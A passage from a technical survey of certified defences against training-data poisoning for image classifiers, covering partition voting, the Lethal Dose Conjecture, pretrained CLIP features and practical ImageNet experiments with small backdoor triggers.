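Bounds on average error carry over least well from MNIST 1/7 to the full dataset. The 7% bound of Steinhardt and colleagues depends on the two classes being well separated, and the full dataset includes pairs, such as 4 and 9, that are closer together.

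A defence that fails on MNIST 1/7 is unlikely to do better on a harder task, so the pair is still useful for finding weaknesses with little compute. Success on 1/7 is much weaker evidence of how a defence will perform on harder tasks. A researcher limited to two-class experiments could at least add 4/9, which takes about as much compute to train on and was nearly three times as easy to damage in Suya and colleagues' tests.

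## Why certified accuracy falls from MNIST to CIFAR-10

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes and training sets of about the same size. Yet with Levine and Feizi's partition voting (DPA), the median certified radius is 448 insertions or deletions on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10.

Most of this 50-fold gap comes from the number of partitions, because a radius can be at most half that number. MNIST has 1,200 partitions and CIFAR-10 has 50, so the maximum radii are 600 and 25, a factor of 24. The remaining factor of two comes from closer votes on CIFAR-10, where the median radius is 36% of the maximum, compared with 75% on MNIST.

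Using more partitions doesn't help on CIFAR-10 because it leaves each network with too little data. With 1,200 partitions of MNIST or 1,000 of CIFAR-10, each network learns from 50 images, about five per class. It then classifies 77% of images correctly on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. Five examples represent handwritten 7s fairly well because 7s all have much the same shape, but five pictures of cats cover very few of the poses, colours and backgrounds in which cats appear.

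The vote itself works well on photographs if the networks start from good features. The label-flip version uses shared SimCLR features, and its median radius on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions is 78% of the ceiling, close to the 75% on MNIST.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi, who also developed Finite Aggregation, propose a general law of this kind. Let u be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learner classifies a given test image correctly with some fixed probability, say 90%. For a training set of n examples, the conjecture is that

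number of poisoned points any defence can tolerate ≤ constant · n/u

More precisely, the conjecture is that for every learner, some attack changes at most this many examples on average and leaves the learner no more likely to be right than a random guess among the classes. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the training labels, such as the constant classifier, which poisoning cannot affect.

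Intuitively, someone who needs u examples to understand a task has to find u clean ones. If n/u of the n training examples are poisoned, a random sample of u examples contains one poisoned example on average.

Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. Suppose the defender makes n/u partitions of u examples each, and the right label leads by a share L of the votes. The radius is then about

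L · n / (2u)

For MNIST, with u = 50 and a lead of 75 percentage points, this gives 0.75 · 60,000/100 = 450. For CIFAR-10, with u = 1,000 and a lead of 36 points, it gives 0.36 · 50,000/2,000 = 9. These values of u are for Levine and Feizi's networks, and the best possible learner may need far fewer examples.

Each test image has its own u. Wang, Levine and Feizi expect 1s to tolerate more poison than 6s, 8s and 9s, because those three digits look more like one another and so take more examples to learn.

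### Three tasks with a proof

Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. One of them represents a classifier with perfect pretrained features. The features already sort the images into one cluster per class, so the learner only has to match labels to clusters, which takes roughly as many examples as there are classes.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten clusters of 5,000, one per class. An attacker wants a picture of a cat to get the wrong label and can swap all the "cat" labels with those of one other class. After a swap with "dog", the learner outputs "cat" exactly as often as it would have output "dog" before. The probabilities of the ten outputs add up to 1, so at least one is 10% or less, and the attacker picks that class. The swap changes 10,000 labels, and no defence can withstand it. But a defender who gives every cluster its most common label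 can withstand any 2,499 label flips. The true limit therefore lies between about 2,500 and 10,000 flips, and both bounds are proportional to the training set size divided by the number of classes.

In another task, the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other, so the learner has to memorise each one. With 1,000 distinct inputs, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples, and poisoning about a thousandth of the training set is enough to defeat any defence. In the remaining task, the points in each class follow a round Gaussian distribution. When a test point is only slightly closer to its own class centre than to the next one, the learner needs many examples to classify it correctly, and an attacker can change the prediction with few poisoned points.

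A more general argument uses two data distributions that require different answers for the same test image. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling the distributions apart takes on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing δ · n examples on average. If δ is 2%, the learner needs about 50 examples and the attacker has to poison about 1,200 of the 60,000 images in MNIST. Proving the conjecture this way would require finding a sufficiently close second distribution for every task.

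The conjecture cannot serve as a certificate, because nobody knows u for real photographs and the constant is unspecified. Constant factors matter a lot in practice. In the example with perfect features, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of four, and most improvements to the voting rule have gained less than that. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtained larger radii from 10 partitions than from 1,000 by analysing the base classifiers. The conjecture is consistent with this improvement but does not imply it.

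### More from each image

If the conjecture is right, a defender can get larger certificates by finding a learner that needs fewer examples and then using more partitions. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this with data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. They kept Levine and Feizi's network design but switched to AutoAugment, a collection of predefined ways to alter images. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 39,209 training images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

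With the new recipes, a network reached its old accuracy with half as many CIFAR-10 images, or a quarter to a third as many traffic-sign images from GTSRB. The researchers then increased the number of partitions until a single network's accuracy fell back to its old level. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble tolerated more than three times as many poisoned points on GTSRB and about twice as many on CIFAR-10, where doubling the median of nine would still give only 18.

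They credit the augmentation, but on CIFAR-10 they also lowered the learning rate and trained for longer. The new networks made 600 passes through their data instead of 200, in batches of 16 images instead of 128, which gives 24 times as many parameter updates for a partition of a given size. Some of the doubling may therefore come from the longer training.

AutoAugment also learns its recipes from data, so a recipe learned from the poisoned training set would let the attacker influence every partition at once. In the experiments, a recipe made for CIFAR-10 and one made for ImageNet gave about the same gain, so the result does not depend on the CIFAR-10 recipe.

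The conjecture also implies that a defence that clearly beats partition voting should contain a more efficient learner. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had tolerated far more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when low clean accuracy was acceptable. They compared images by histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the edges in a picture. When Wang, Levine and Feizi gave DPA a nearest-neighbour base classifier that also used HOG, the two defences had similar curves, which showed that the earlier difference had come from the features and not from the certificate.

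### Pretrained encoders

A defender can also take features from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on other data, and train only a small classifier on them. Jia and colleagues did this in 2020 with Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, and bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly. They could also cut each classifier's training sample from 500 images to 100. With 1,000 classifiers, this raises the largest certifiable radius from 65 modifications to about 325.

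*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* gives figures for a stronger encoder. Liu, Qu, Jia and Gong used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. They chose the sample size or the number of neighbours separately for each kind of feature, so as to maximise the average certified size. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

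| Method and features | Clean accuracy | Average certified size |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging, linear classifier on pixels | 35.8% | 21.2 |
| Bagging, ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 56.6% | 20.7 |
| Bagging, linear classifier on CLIP features | 90.7% | 359.0 |
| Nearest neighbours, pixels | 22.9% | 187.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, HOG features | 32.7% | 164.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP features | 86.5% | 929.4 |

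The averages include only correctly classified images, which favours inaccurate classifiers. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels has an average of 187.8 but gets 77% of the images wrong. If wrong predictions counted as zero, its average would be 43, compared with 12 for bagging with ResNet-18 and 326 for bagging with CLIP.

ResNet-18 reaches 95.3% accuracy and the linear classifier on CLIP features reaches 95.4% when both are trained on all 50,000 images without any defence. But bagging certifies 17 times as many poisoned points with the CLIP classifier, because that classifier needs far fewer examples to become accurate.

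Nearest neighbours does even better because each poisoned point can replace only one voter. The vote includes up to 5,000 training images, so the largest possible radius is about 2,500, the same as for the defender with perfect clusters in the example above.

In the same study, bagging with CLIP features had an average certified size of 70.3 on STL10, which has ten classes and 5,000 training images, and 19.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. CIFAR-10 had the largest average certified size of the three, as the conjecture predicts, because it has 5,000 training images per class and the other two have 500. Tiny-ImageNet probably had a smaller certified size than STL10 because its classes are harder to tell apart. Its clean accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% on STL10.

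*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies few-shot classification, where the defender has only a handful of labelled images per class. Its method measures the distance from a test image's features to those of each labelled image in a class, discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It combines this average with the distance to a text description of the class, which the attacker cannot alter. On a few-shot version of CIFAR with five classes and ten images of each, the method's clean accuracy was 98%, compared with 88% for FCert, an earlier certified method that uses only image features. On a few-shot version of ImageNet with three poisoned images, its certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert.

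These percentages are not comparable with results for the standard CIFAR-10 test, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' 2026 experiments on that test still use the older SimCLR features that Levine and Feizi trained.

### Trusting the pretraining data

A certificate that relies on a pretrained encoder also has an unstated budget for poisoning in the encoder's own training data. Bagging with CLIP features is certified against an average of 359 poisoned points among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but against none among the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train CLIP. All 1,000 base classifiers use the same encoder, so a poisoned encoder could mislead them all, and the vote would offer no protection.

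Jia and colleagues explicitly assume a clean pretrained network. Liu, Qu, Jia and Gong make the same assumption, acknowledging that attackers can poison encoders but leaving that problem outside their study. The assumption is strong for CLIP because its training data came from the public internet, where attackers can most easily plant images. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) treats poisoned captions as a threat. During training, its method periodically matches each image with a more suitable caption from a pool, so that the encoder does not keep learning from a false one.

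In the extreme case, the defender needs no CIFAR-10 training images, because CLIP can label a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. No attack on those training images can change the result, so every radius is infinite, but only because the defender trusts CLIP's training data instead. A fairer test measures what the untrusted images add, as Sosnin and colleagues did with retinal scans. When the attacker could change each pixel by slightly more than 0.02, about 500 altered scans in a batch of 6,000 were enough to remove any provable benefit.

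The pretraining data may also include the classes in the test. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, and 400 million captioned images from the internet almost certainly show all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The certificate is still valid, but the defender only has to learn from the untrusted images which label goes with a group of pictures that the encoder already places together, not what a dog looks like. These results may not carry over to images unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as scans of a rare disease.

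Some experiments suggest that the overlap between the encoder's training data and the CIFAR-10 classes is only part of the explanation. SimCLR learned useful features from CIFAR-10 without any labels, and the truck-and-ship experiment led to similar conclusions with networks trained on neither class. Removing the ten CIFAR-10 classes from an encoder's training data and repeating the bagging test would measure the overlap's effect directly.

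### Larger datasets and the cost of voting

A larger training set allows more partitions only if the task doesn't become harder at the same time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested DPA on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Even so, the ensembles had at most 16 partitions:

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per class in each partition | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Largest possible radius |
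|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5 | 77% | 96% | 600 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 18 | 74% | 89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 56% | 70% | 25 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 16 | 80 | 11% | 18% | 8 |

A single network trained on all the ImageNet images was 52.5% accurate. Splitting the images into three partitions lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and can certify predictions against at most one insertion or deletion. When the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, accuracy fell less, from 97% for the single network to 83% with 16 partitions.

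The study suggests a way to choose the number of partitions that takes little computation. The defender trains a single network on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until its accuracy is no longer acceptable, then divides the size of the training set by the smallest number of images that gave acceptable accuracy. The result is close to n/u, except that it uses the defender's own learner instead of the best possible one. This method can give too few partitions because the vote is sometimes much more accurate than the individual networks, as with 3,000 partitions of MNIST.

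Voting need not make training slower. The computation in most networks grows with the square of layer width, so the experimenters divided the width by the square root of the number of partitions. On one graphics processor, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, while the single wide network took 5.3 hours. Classifying the 50,000 validation images was slower with voting, at 78 seconds instead of 14.

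The experimenters also attacked these ensembles directly, which is rarely done on images. They added a single black pixel to 1,281 training images, or 0.1% of the set, and labelled them all as one class. The backdoor worked on 67% of test images with the single network but on only 0.35% with 16 partitions, even though the certificate covers at most eight poisoned points. Each partition contained only about 80 of the altered images, too few for a network to learn such a faint trigger. A black square of 16 by 16 pixels was much easier to learn, and with 384 poisoned images it worked more than 97% of the time against both the single network and the ensemble.

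### Comparing two CIFAR-10 figures

The CIFAR-10 figures of nine and 359 come from different classifiers and were calculated differently. Nine is the median over the whole test set for 50 networks trained from scratch on 1,000 images each, with each modified image counted twice. The figure of 359 is the average over correctly classified images for 1,000 linear classifiers on CLIP features, with each modified image counted once. A better comparison for 359 is 20.7, which the same study obtained with the same certificate and the same number of classifiers, but with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

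An experimenter can credit an improvement to a certificate or a voting rule only if the features, augmentation and network architecture stay the same. Changing any of these can change how many images a base classifier needs, and so the certified radius, even if the proof is no better. The amount of training matters too, and so does the number of networks, as the gains from boosted DPA show. Rose and Oprea used ten times as many networks for MNIST as for CIFAR-10, so a small part of the drop they found between the two datasets probably comes from less precise estimates of the vote.

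When two methods use the same base classifier, their partitions or samples should be the same size. When the base classifiers differ, each method should use the size that suits it best, chosen on separate validation images for an attack budget stated in advance. A fixed size would put the more data-efficient learner at a disadvantage, because its main benefit is that it can work with smaller samples.
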